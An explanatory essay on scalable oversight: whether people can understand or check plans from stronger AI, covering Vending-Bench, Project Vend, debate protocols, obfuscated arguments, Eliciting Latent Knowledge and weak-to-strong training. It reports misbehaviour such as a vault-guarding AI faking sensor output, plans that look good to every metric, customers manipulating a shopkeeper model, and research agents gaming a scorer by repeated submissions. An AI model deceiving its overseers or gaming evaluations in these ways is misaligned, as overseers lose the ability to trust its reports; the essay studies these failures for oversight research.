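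This is rapid progress on work much more varied than METR's programming tasks. But the client has already decided what to make and can judge it on delivery, so the index measures skill at carrying out a brief. Barak and Edelman expected AI to excel at this kind of work. In a test of strategy, the AI would have to decide which product the client should sell.

### Can AI run a small business?

Running a business comes closer to open-ended strategy, because the AI has to decide what to sell, what to charge and when to change course. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave AI models $500 and a simulated vending machine. The models had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. Each of these tasks is easy, so the hard part was doing them consistently for months.

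The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried finished with about $840. But the model's worst run ended with less than the original $500. Models sometimes acted as if an order had arrived when it had not, and then failed to recover. One tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns did not generally start when a model's memory filled up, so a larger memory might not have prevented them. They look more like the case in the first row of the compounding table, where nobody notices a failed step.

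Later models did better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in a harder version that lasted a simulated year. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. At least in this simulation, better planning over the year would still have made much more money. But the simulation's rules stay the same, so it lacks the growing uncertainty that Barak and Edelman's argument depends on.

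Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried a real shop. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and when somebody offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind. Real customers also looked for weaknesses, as KataGo's opponents did. They talked it into giving them discounts, and journalists at the Wall Street Journal later persuaded another version to give its stock away.

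The shop mostly stopped losing money later in 2025, after Anthropic switched to newer models and gave them better tools. Anthropic also appointed a second AI as chief executive to set targets and restrain the shopkeeper's generosity. This was of limited use because the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. A simple requirement to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more.

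This result fits Barak and Edelman's view that AI is most useful where somebody can check each piece of work. The result is weak evidence about AI chief executives in general, because this one managed a single shop and was a version of Claude with much the same faults as the shopkeeper.

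## Would a superior plan be beyond human comprehension?

Anthropic's staff could see that the AI shopkeeper was making a mistake when it sold metal cubes at a loss, because they understood the business better than it did. If a superintelligence did something equally strange, people might not be able to tell whether it was a mistake or a brilliant move. "Beyond comprehension" can mean four things.

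| What people may be unable to do | What it would mean for the health minister |
|---|---|
| Predict the plan | The minister can't say what the AI will recommend |
| Invent the plan | The ministry would not have found it without the AI |
| Recognise the plan as good | The AI presents the plan, but the ministry's experts can't tell that it would work |
| Understand the plan afterwards | The epidemic ends, but the experts still can't say why the plan worked |

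People can fail at some of these and succeed at others. The programmers in Good's example didn't foresee the computer's triangle proof, but they could follow it at once. Conversely, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Vinge, who also wrote science fiction, once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, explains the difficulty using chess. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they had to build it without knowing which moves it would make.

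They did know that it would try to win. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about the chess program Stockfish 17. They could not predict its moves in a game against them, but they could easily predict that it would win. They expect that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, their actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

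You can predict how a game will end without being able to predict the moves that lead there. Arbital explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you can't tell which it will choose, so you give each a 5 per cent chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random with those same chances. Your forecast of the next move is identical for both opponents, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move that looks terrible is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, you have probably missed something.

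Predicting the result is harder outside chess. Stockfish wins reliably because chess involves no luck, and people know Stockfish's goal. A superintelligence that wanted to prevent an epidemic could fail because of chance events that no planner could foresee, and people might not know its goal. Arbital suggests that they could still recognise good design, as someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that the cables carried power efficiently. But the health minister also needs to know what a plan is for.

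Surprising behaviour doesn't prove that a system is clever. An AI running a vending machine, for example, unexpectedly reported its daily fee to the FBI. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI may be unpredictable because it considers options that people rarely think of, even if it is less competent than they are overall.

### What Yampolskiy's proof establishes

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned Vingean unpredictability into a proof by contradiction. He supposes that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

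The proof shows that no unaided person can predict every choice of a better chooser, but they could still predict most of them. A weak chess player can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen, and the grandmaster's advantage may come from only a few moves in each game. The proof also doesn't apply to someone who can run a copy of the system to see what it would do, though they would be relying on the copy's intelligence instead of their own.

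Yampolskiy accepts that people may still predict an AI's behaviour better than chance, and that being unpredictable is not the same as being unexplainable. People can also set limits on what a plan could achieve without knowing the plan. For example, a chess player with only a king left can't checkmate anyone, however clever they are. Yampolskiy quotes a similar argument from chemistry, that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

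Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible doesn't follow from the proof. Suppose an AI may only choose the order in which a ministry buys five approved vaccines. If the ministry has checked that all 120 possible sequences are acceptable, it doesn't need to predict which one the AI will choose. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepts that people can fully verify and control a simple tic-tac-toe program. The difficulty is making sure that a more capable system has only the options people have checked.

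### Rich domains and the air conditioner

This is much harder in what AI safety researchers call a rich domain. A domain is rich for a particular mind if it has too many possible strategies for that mind to search and its known rules don't let that mind easily rule out unexpected ways of reaching a goal. Tic-tac-toe is not rich for humans, because anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw against a perfect player.

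Tic-tac-toe played in the real world might be rich, however, because a program could act outside the game. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a program that uses its own circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The example is far-fetched, but an AI that buys vaccines would have easier ways to get around its limits. If it also wrote reports explaining its choices, it could use them to influence officials.

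Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases in which an agent knows facts that people don't, and can use them to form plans that people would not recognise in advance as good. Its example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They might understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know the physics that makes it work.

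The example depends on nobody switching the machine on or explaining it. If somebody switched it on, the owner of the house would soon feel the cold air. A teacher could start from the familiar fact that wet skin feels cold as it dries, then explain that the machine cools air by making a liquid evaporate. People in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today, so they lacked knowledge, which can be taught. The example therefore shows that people may fail to recognise a good plan in advance, but not that they could never understand it.

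This failure would still matter if people could not safely try the plan first, or if only the AI seeking their approval could explain it. Yampolskiy quotes two arguments for expecting such plans. The first is that human psychology is complicated, and people have often been surprised by new ways of exploiting it. The second is that people in earlier centuries failed to foresee what later generations would be able to do, and there is little reason to think that people today are the first to know all the laws of nature. The first argument seems stronger, because people know the laws of ordinary chemistry much better than they know what will persuade a crowd.

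### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess can be used to test whether people can learn from a system that plays better than they do. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that AlphaZero's neural network contained many human chess concepts, even though it had not been trained on any human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) later looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have.

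AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it considered worse. They looked for a set of weights, v, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score at every step t:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers for the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the list for a worse one. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Among the sets of weights that met this condition, the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, which usually leaves most weights at zero. They treated each set chosen this way as a possible concept, a reason for preferring one plan to another. For some concepts they reversed the inequality to capture plans that avoid something.

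They then kept only concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't already know them. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because these did not seem new to human chess.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts. They first attempted a set of puzzles. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's solutions, without naming or explaining the concepts, and gave them new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

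| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 25 to 47 per cent. They did better on eight of the concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because there were only four players and some puzzles may have been easier than others. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves, and there was no comparison group to rule this out. The results also provide little evidence about the many concepts that the researchers removed before the test.

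One chess puzzle shows how a plan can be hard to find but easy to explain. A grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 first, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then moved it to e3. The pawn's move weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. A casual player can follow this explanation, though checking that the sacrifice works takes much more calculation.

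The concept behind the puzzle was harder to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe it as using the opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals, but they say this may not fully capture it and that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's two example puzzles have in common. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept improved from none out of four to two out of four. People may therefore be able to learn part of a superior system's skill even if no one can state what they have learned.

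Other chess systems may be harder to learn from. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers. Those layers may use concepts that people don't have, or they may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

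Grandmasters have studied the games of stronger programs for decades and still can't beat those programs. Some of the programs' strength must therefore come from something people can't copy, such as calculating millions of moves. Understanding a program's moves after a game doesn't enable a player to find such moves during the next one.

### Can people understand AI proofs?

AI systems also produced hundreds of new mathematical proofs in 2026. OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, and the next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood almost none of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. People could therefore have good reason to believe such a result before they understood it.

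One of the proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. She told Aaronson, her husband, that the paper was impossible to read without AI help and that its central construction was "some alien craziness". But the paper was hard to read partly because it was badly written. When she asked Astra, an OpenAI model, what one important step achieved, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the paper.

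Other proofs contained familiar ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised his own favourite technique in the solutions to two very different problems, according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). AlphaZero's new concepts also often combined known chess ideas in unusual ways. Such an idea may be hard to think of, but experts who know its parts have a good chance of understanding it.

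Experts quickly understood another AI proof, of a conjecture Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The conjecture is about certain formulas with many yes-or-no inputs and a result between 0 and 1. They proposed that if the result varies by a reasonable amount, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. The new proof shows that this influence is at least about 1/d⁶, where d measures the complexity of the formula.

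The proof matters because such formulas describe how likely a quantum computer is to answer yes to a question about its data. An ordinary computer can read the most influential piece of data, then the next, and so on until the answer is almost certain. So a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary computer.

The startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased version of Claude to find a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and announced it in early November. Within days, Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that experts had gone over the proof and understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an explanation for other specialists. Aaronson, who had helped pose the problem, did not yet understand the proof himself. Human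 understanding of a result may mean that a few specialists understand it and everyone else trusts them, as was already common in mathematics before AI.

The Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about how prime numbers are distributed, is a harder case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude later that month. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean and that no human has read all of it. At one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, reading it would take more than eight years. McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians will need years to extract the ideas and explain them in their own terms.

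The proof's length doesn't show that people can't understand its ideas. Lean proofs spell out many steps that mathematicians would skip, and the first proof of a theorem is often not the simplest. A reader of Aaronson's post suggested that a human might have proved the result months earlier in about 2 per cent of the length. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to spend less effort on being first to prove things and more on "proof digestion", which includes finding a better proof and explaining it well.

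A plan that experts could eventually understand might still be incomprehensible when somebody has to approve it. A health minister may have only a few days to understand a plan for responding to an epidemic before the epidemic changes and the plan is out of date. Mathematicians can take years to understand a proof because a correct proof stays correct.

### Plans with no short explanation

People usually understand large things by dividing them into parts. This would not work for a plan whose merit came from thousands of small interactions among all its parts. If the government can open or close the schools in each of 40 regions, and every region affects every other, there are 780 pairs to consider. The AI might recommend closing the schools in one region because of 39 small effects, none of which would be a good enough reason alone. The ministry could say that the AI chose the combination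 with the fewest expected deaths, but it might have no simpler reason to give for closing those particular schools.

The minister could reject this plan and choose the best one that the ministry understood. If the AI's plan would save 10,400 lives and the simpler plan would save 10,000, 400 more people would die because the ministry insisted on a plan it understood. Whether people should worry about opaque plans depends partly on the size of this difference, which nobody has measured for real policies.

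The clearest known examples of such plans come from chess endgames. Computers have worked backwards from the end of the game to find the best move in every position with up to seven pieces. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, if the players ignore the rule that limits play without a capture or a pawn move. For long stretches, even strong players can't see why one move brings the win closer and another doesn't. The computer's method is easy to explain, but nobody has found a short explanation of the moves themselves. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may look similar for now, though mathematicians have barely begun to study it.

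No such plan is known for an economy, an epidemic or a war. This is weak evidence that none exists, because no AI has yet shown that it can plan far better than people in these areas. But one reason to expect such plans to work less well there than in chess is that the rules of chess determine exactly how the pieces interact, whereas the ministry would have to estimate its 780 effects from a few weeks of data. A plan that depended on all of them might look good mostly because of errors in the estimates. Opaque plans are more likely to be worth following where planners have plenty of precise data, as they do for a power grid or a delivery network.

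## When is checking a plan easier than making it?

A health minister who couldn't have made a plan, and can't fully follow it, might still be able to check it. People often check answers they could not easily have found. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 could divide it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. Anyone given the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication.

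In computer science, a certificate is evidence that makes an answer easy to check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the standard example, a list of choices that meets a set of conditions. Suppose the ministry wants to close schools in at most 15 of its 40 regions, so that each of the 60 busiest travel routes has closed schools at at least one end. Finding such a list among the 1.1 trillion combinations could take a very long time, but a clerk can check a proposed list against the routes in a few minutes.

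The same list doesn't show that 15 is the smallest number that would work. Proving that would require ruling out every list of 14, and most computer scientists believe that such claims often have no short proof. The list shows that the plan meets the ministry's condition, but not that meeting it will slow the epidemic.

### Why plans rarely come with a certificate

A plan is usually meant to produce results, which nobody can inspect before they happen. Barak and Edelman make this point about business strategies, and it also applies to much of the epidemic plan, whose effects can take weeks or years to appear.

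Some of a plan's effects never become visible. After the epidemic, the ministry can count the deaths but not the people the plan saved, because it can't observe what would have happened without the plan. Other effects are irreversible. The ministry could try most measures in one region first, but it couldn't safely try a vaccine that spreads from person to person, because nobody could recall it once it was released.

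The analysis behind a plan can also contain faults that are hard to see in the final document. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI researcher that calculates results for hundreds of groups of people and then reports only the most surprising one. Every number in the report could be correct and the conclusion still worthless. Finding ways for a weaker judge to assess a stronger system's work correctly is called scalable oversight.

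### Debate between two AI systems

One proposal is to have a second AI system look for the faults. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a game in which two systems, possibly copies of each other, answer the same question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge. The judge decides which system gave the most useful true information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Both systems can defend the same answer, so neither has to lie.

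Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement only has to answer the one before, so the systems don't list everything that matters about either place. If the first system now switches to Hawaii, it loses because it has abandoned its original answer. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

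Debate could help with plans like the queen sacrifice that Barak and Edelman describe, whose full justification is an enormous tree of moves. If there are 30 options at each of the next 10 turns, counting both players' turns, there are 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, possible lines of play. A judge who read one line a second would need about 19 million years to read them all.

The judge could instead ask the system that proposed the sacrifice to play it out against a critic. The critic plays a reply meant to refute the sacrifice, the proposer plays its best answer, and they continue for 10 turns. This leaves the judge a single line of play to check instead of the whole tree, and the judge only has to see who is winning at the end of it. The line gives the same verdict as the whole tree if both systems play their best moves, but it proves little if the critic misses the best reply.

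### What the theory guarantees

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can in theory settle any problem in PSPACE (problems that need a moderate amount of memory), including planning with partial information over a limited number of steps. A judge who can only check certificates is limited to NP, a class that is probably much smaller. If the ministry had an exact model of the epidemic, a perfect debate could therefore establish whether any plan would meet its target.

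Suppose, for example, that an AI uses an epidemic model to forecast infections hour by hour for 1,024 hours, or about six weeks, and a critic disputes the final figure. The AI states what the model gives after 512 hours, and the critic chooses which half to challenge. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single hour, which the judge can work out.

The judge may need to read very little to check a long calculation. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes out every elementary step and the critic points to one mistake. If the calculation has about a billion steps, the judge needs to read only 33 bits (yes-or-no values): 30 to locate the disputed step and three to check it.

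The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge follows an exact procedure without mistakes. This is why Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. A human judge may reject a true statement because it conflicts with something they already believe, or miss a flaw in an argument full of unfamiliar terms. Experiments provide some evidence that debate helps judges with limited knowledge, but they can't show that it would work with a superintelligence.

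Chance also makes the epidemic plan harder to check. In the earlier example of ten infected travellers, each infection had about a 20.3 per cent chance of dying out by itself. A dishonest proposer could present a forecast in which all ten die out. Each event is plausible, so the critic has no single step to attack, but the chance of all ten happening is about one in eight million. If the forecast comes from a computer program, the ministry can prevent this trick by choosing the random numbers itself. Irving and colleagues doubted that real AI systems could learn to debate this way about chaotic systems, and they left the problem open.

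Even without chance, a debate about a country may end at a question the judge can't answer, such as whether people will obey a second lockdown, whereas the hour-by-hour calculation ends in simple arithmetic. The judge would then know exactly what the two systems disagree about but not which is right. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater that admits a question is too hard and can defend that view. This would make the debate more honest, but the minister would still have to decide on the lockdown.

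### Flaws that nobody can find

A critic may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. For example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest proposer can still argue that the number has no factors by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that each range contains none. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which one would take much of the work of finding a factor, and that can be far too hard for any computer.

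In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. They don't think the prime number example would defeat a real debate, because the honest side could explain why factors are hard to find. But when they tested debate with people, a dishonest debater could apparently construct similar arguments for every physics question they were studying.

The debater starts with a wrong answer and keeps adding relevant claims, each with about a 50 per cent chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in 1,000. The debater therefore almost certainly has a false claim to build on, and neither side knows which one it is.

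An honest argument and a dishonest one can look the same to the judge, because both are long, one side vouches for the argument, and the other insists there must be a mistake somewhere. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 100 steps at random will find the mistake only 10 per cent of the time. An epidemic plan that relies on 1,000 local estimates could easily have this problem, even if the AI that wrote it was not trying to deceive anyone.

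*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem with a form of debate that an honest system can win with limited computing power. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

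### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the critic's job. One system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then chooses a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly.

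Suppose a dishonest argument depends on ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and still reject the conclusion. If the prover picks a claim and bets that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 points when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

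The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding a mistake where neither system can find it.

The disadvantage is that the estimator can treat a correct argument in the same way. If all ten claims are true, its probabilities are each off by only 10 percentage points, although it has wrongly rejected the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be no more than

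ρ × ε

A lower ρ means a more stable argument. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true has a ρ of 10. Suppose instead that a conclusion needs the support of most published studies, and two-thirds support it. A quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

An honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and knows the answer to each smaller claim. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, and this caution could lead the ministry to reject a good plan. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, but the minister may face one decision that matters more than all the others. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the mistake.

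Li and colleagues have since replaced the probabilities with random checks. Suppose the proposer claims that two-thirds of the studies support closing schools, when most don't. At least a quarter of the studies it counts as support must then be false examples, so a critic that picks one at random has at least a 25 per cent chance of catching the lie. If the proposer claims support from only 50 of 99 studies, the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive, because one false example would change the result, and the proposer loses.

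The systems may have to break each study down further before a person can judge it. With three levels of this kind, each debate has at least a one in 64 chance of ending at a false claim. About 190 debates would give a 95 per cent chance of catching the lie at least once. If each breakdown produced 99 claims, a person checking everything would have to look at about 970,000 claims.

This guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other system does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method that relies only on people's verdicts, without information about how they reach them, can do much better on such arguments. So better debate rules alone can't remove the difficulty.

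These results suggest that the minister should ask for a plan with some slack. Suppose a plan has six measures and will work if any four succeed, and the proposer claims that all six will. If the plan would in fact fail, at least three measures must fail, so checking one at random has at least a 50 per cent chance of picking a failing measure. If the plan needs all six, a single failure could ruin it, and a random check would have only a one in six chance of picking that measure. A plan with slack is also safer to carry out. An opaque plan that depends on hundreds of small effects would meet the minister's requirement only if it could still work despite errors in many of them.

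All this still relies on a person who can tell whether a measure will work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies people checking a single AI's answers, bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Someone has to estimate both rates, which would be hard for a new virus. If all the experts share a mistaken belief about how the virus spreads, repeating the check won't help. Debaters may also have other aims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a system could argue honestly and still use its statements to disclose information it should have kept private.

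### A plan that looks good to every sensor

In an obfuscated argument, neither system knows where the flaw is. An AI might also know what is wrong with its plan and not reveal it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, explain this problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the cameras and other sensors would show after each possible series of actions, and chooses the series that looks best to its owners. Those actions might keep the diamond safe, but they might equally let a thief take it and fake the camera's picture, because both would look the same on screen.

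The AI may have information that distinguishes the two cases, since it had to work out how the fake picture would come about. Its owners could therefore try to train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?" It might become a "direct translator", which reports this information, or a "human simulator", which gives the answer that a person looking at the screen would believe.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
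|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took the diamond and faked the picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

The owners can grade the answers in the first two rows, and both kinds of system get full marks. In the third row, owners who trust the camera would mark the true answer wrong, so training on such cases would favour the human simulator.

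In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. An honest system and a human simulator can behave identically in every case the trainers are able to grade, so the feedback gives no reason to prefer either.

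The theorem doesn't show that such training usually fails, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internal workings. ARC, which published the vault report, describes the main difficulty as translating between the AI's model of the world and a person's. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes giving a system descriptions of weaker and stronger judges during training, in the hope that it will later answer as if an ideal judge were grading it. This might work, but nobody could be certain that it had from the system's answers alone.

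The epidemic plan could fail in the same way as the vault. Suppose the AI recommends stricter rules about who can get a test or a hospital bed. Recorded infections, admissions and hospital deaths might all fall while more people died at home. The ministry could discover what only the AI knew by visiting a random sample of homes. But an AI that knew about the visits might find a plan that looked good to the visitors too. A critic in a debate could help if it noticed the trick and could direct the judge to evidence that nobody had tampered with.

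### Can one program prove that another is safe?

Some researchers have argued that checking a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their argument starts with Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, Halt, existed. Somebody could then write a second program that runs Halt on its own code, then runs forever if Halt predicts it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts it will run forever. Halt would be wrong about this program either way, so Halt can't exist.

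*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) extends this to safety. Suppose a procedure called Harm could correctly determine whether any program would hurt people. For any program T, running on an isolated computer where it can't hurt anyone, we could write a larger program that runs T and, if T ever stops, releases a dangerous virus. The larger program hurts people if and only if T stops, so applying Harm to it would tell us whether T stops. Turing had proved that no procedure can determine this for every T, so Harm cannot exist.

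Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. Their proof is correct, but it concerns a procedure that must give the right answer about every program. The ministry doesn't need such a procedure, because it could approve only plans that it has a proof meet certain conditions. It would reject some safe plans because nobody could find a proof, but it would never have to decide whether a strange program like the one with the virus was safe.

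Engineers already use such proofs, called formal verification, for systems like train schedules. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this can help with a superintelligence, because a machine that could deal with epidemics or poverty would be too complex and take in too much of the world. But the ministry could restrict the plan instead of the machine that writes it. Suppose the plan must be a table showing whether schools are open in each of 40 regions at each of four levels of infection. A simple program could check all 160 entries and confirm, for example, that schools in every region are open at the lowest level. This check wouldn't stop the AI from doing harm in other ways, such as misleading officials.

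A proof about the table also can't establish how parents will react when the schools close, or whether closing them will save lives. The ministry needs evidence from the world for this, and it could ask for a plan that provides some along the way. The plan might start with reversible measures in a few regions, state what the figures should show after two weeks, and stop if they don't show it. But if infections double every four days, they will grow about elevenfold in those two weeks wherever the ministry has not yet acted.

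## How well do people oversee systems stronger than themselves?

Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so researchers study oversight by pairing an ordinary AI system with a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller AI model. They mostly use questions whose answers they already know, so they can count the judge's mistakes. Other researchers observe what people do with finished work from an AI.

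### The first experiments

An early design called sandwiching uses a model that knows more about a subject than its supervisors but less than experts do. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave non-experts hard test questions and let them consult an unreliable chatbot. With its help, the non-experts did better than either they or the chatbot had done alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises other early work, which found that AI-written criticism helped people notice flaws in summaries and computer code, although the AI critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise.

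Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In several tests, the judge had to answer questions about a text that only the debaters or the adviser could read. Very short debates didn't help judges in 2022, but in 2023 and 2024 judges did better with a debate than with one adviser. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many human judges chose the wrong answer because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

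The advantage of debate shrank when judges could see everything the debaters could. Debate had apparently helped partly because the debaters found the right passage for the judges, which is easier than helping someone follow a difficult argument. A health minister who has all the ministry's data but can't follow the AI's reasoning needs help understanding the argument.

### Weak teachers and strong students

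People also oversee AI systems by training them. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak model could teach a strong one, using a method that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. The score is the share of the gap that the student closes despite its poor teacher:

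gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the copy trained on correct answers 90 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student can beat its teacher because it already knows a lot about the subject and uses the teacher's labels mainly to learn what the task is.

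AI agents have since outperformed people at improving these methods, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent a week adjusting four earlier methods and recovered at most 23 per cent of the gap. Nine AI agents built on Claude then recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, it improved performance by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

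The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and learned from the score which version was correct.

Two results are discouraging for anyone hoping to teach a superintelligence to handle a new kind of problem. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when teacher and student were closer in ability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image-recognition models on pictures that were corrupted in various ways, unlike their training data. In 11 of 19 cases, the strong model did worse than its weak teacher.

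### Debates before people and weaker AIs

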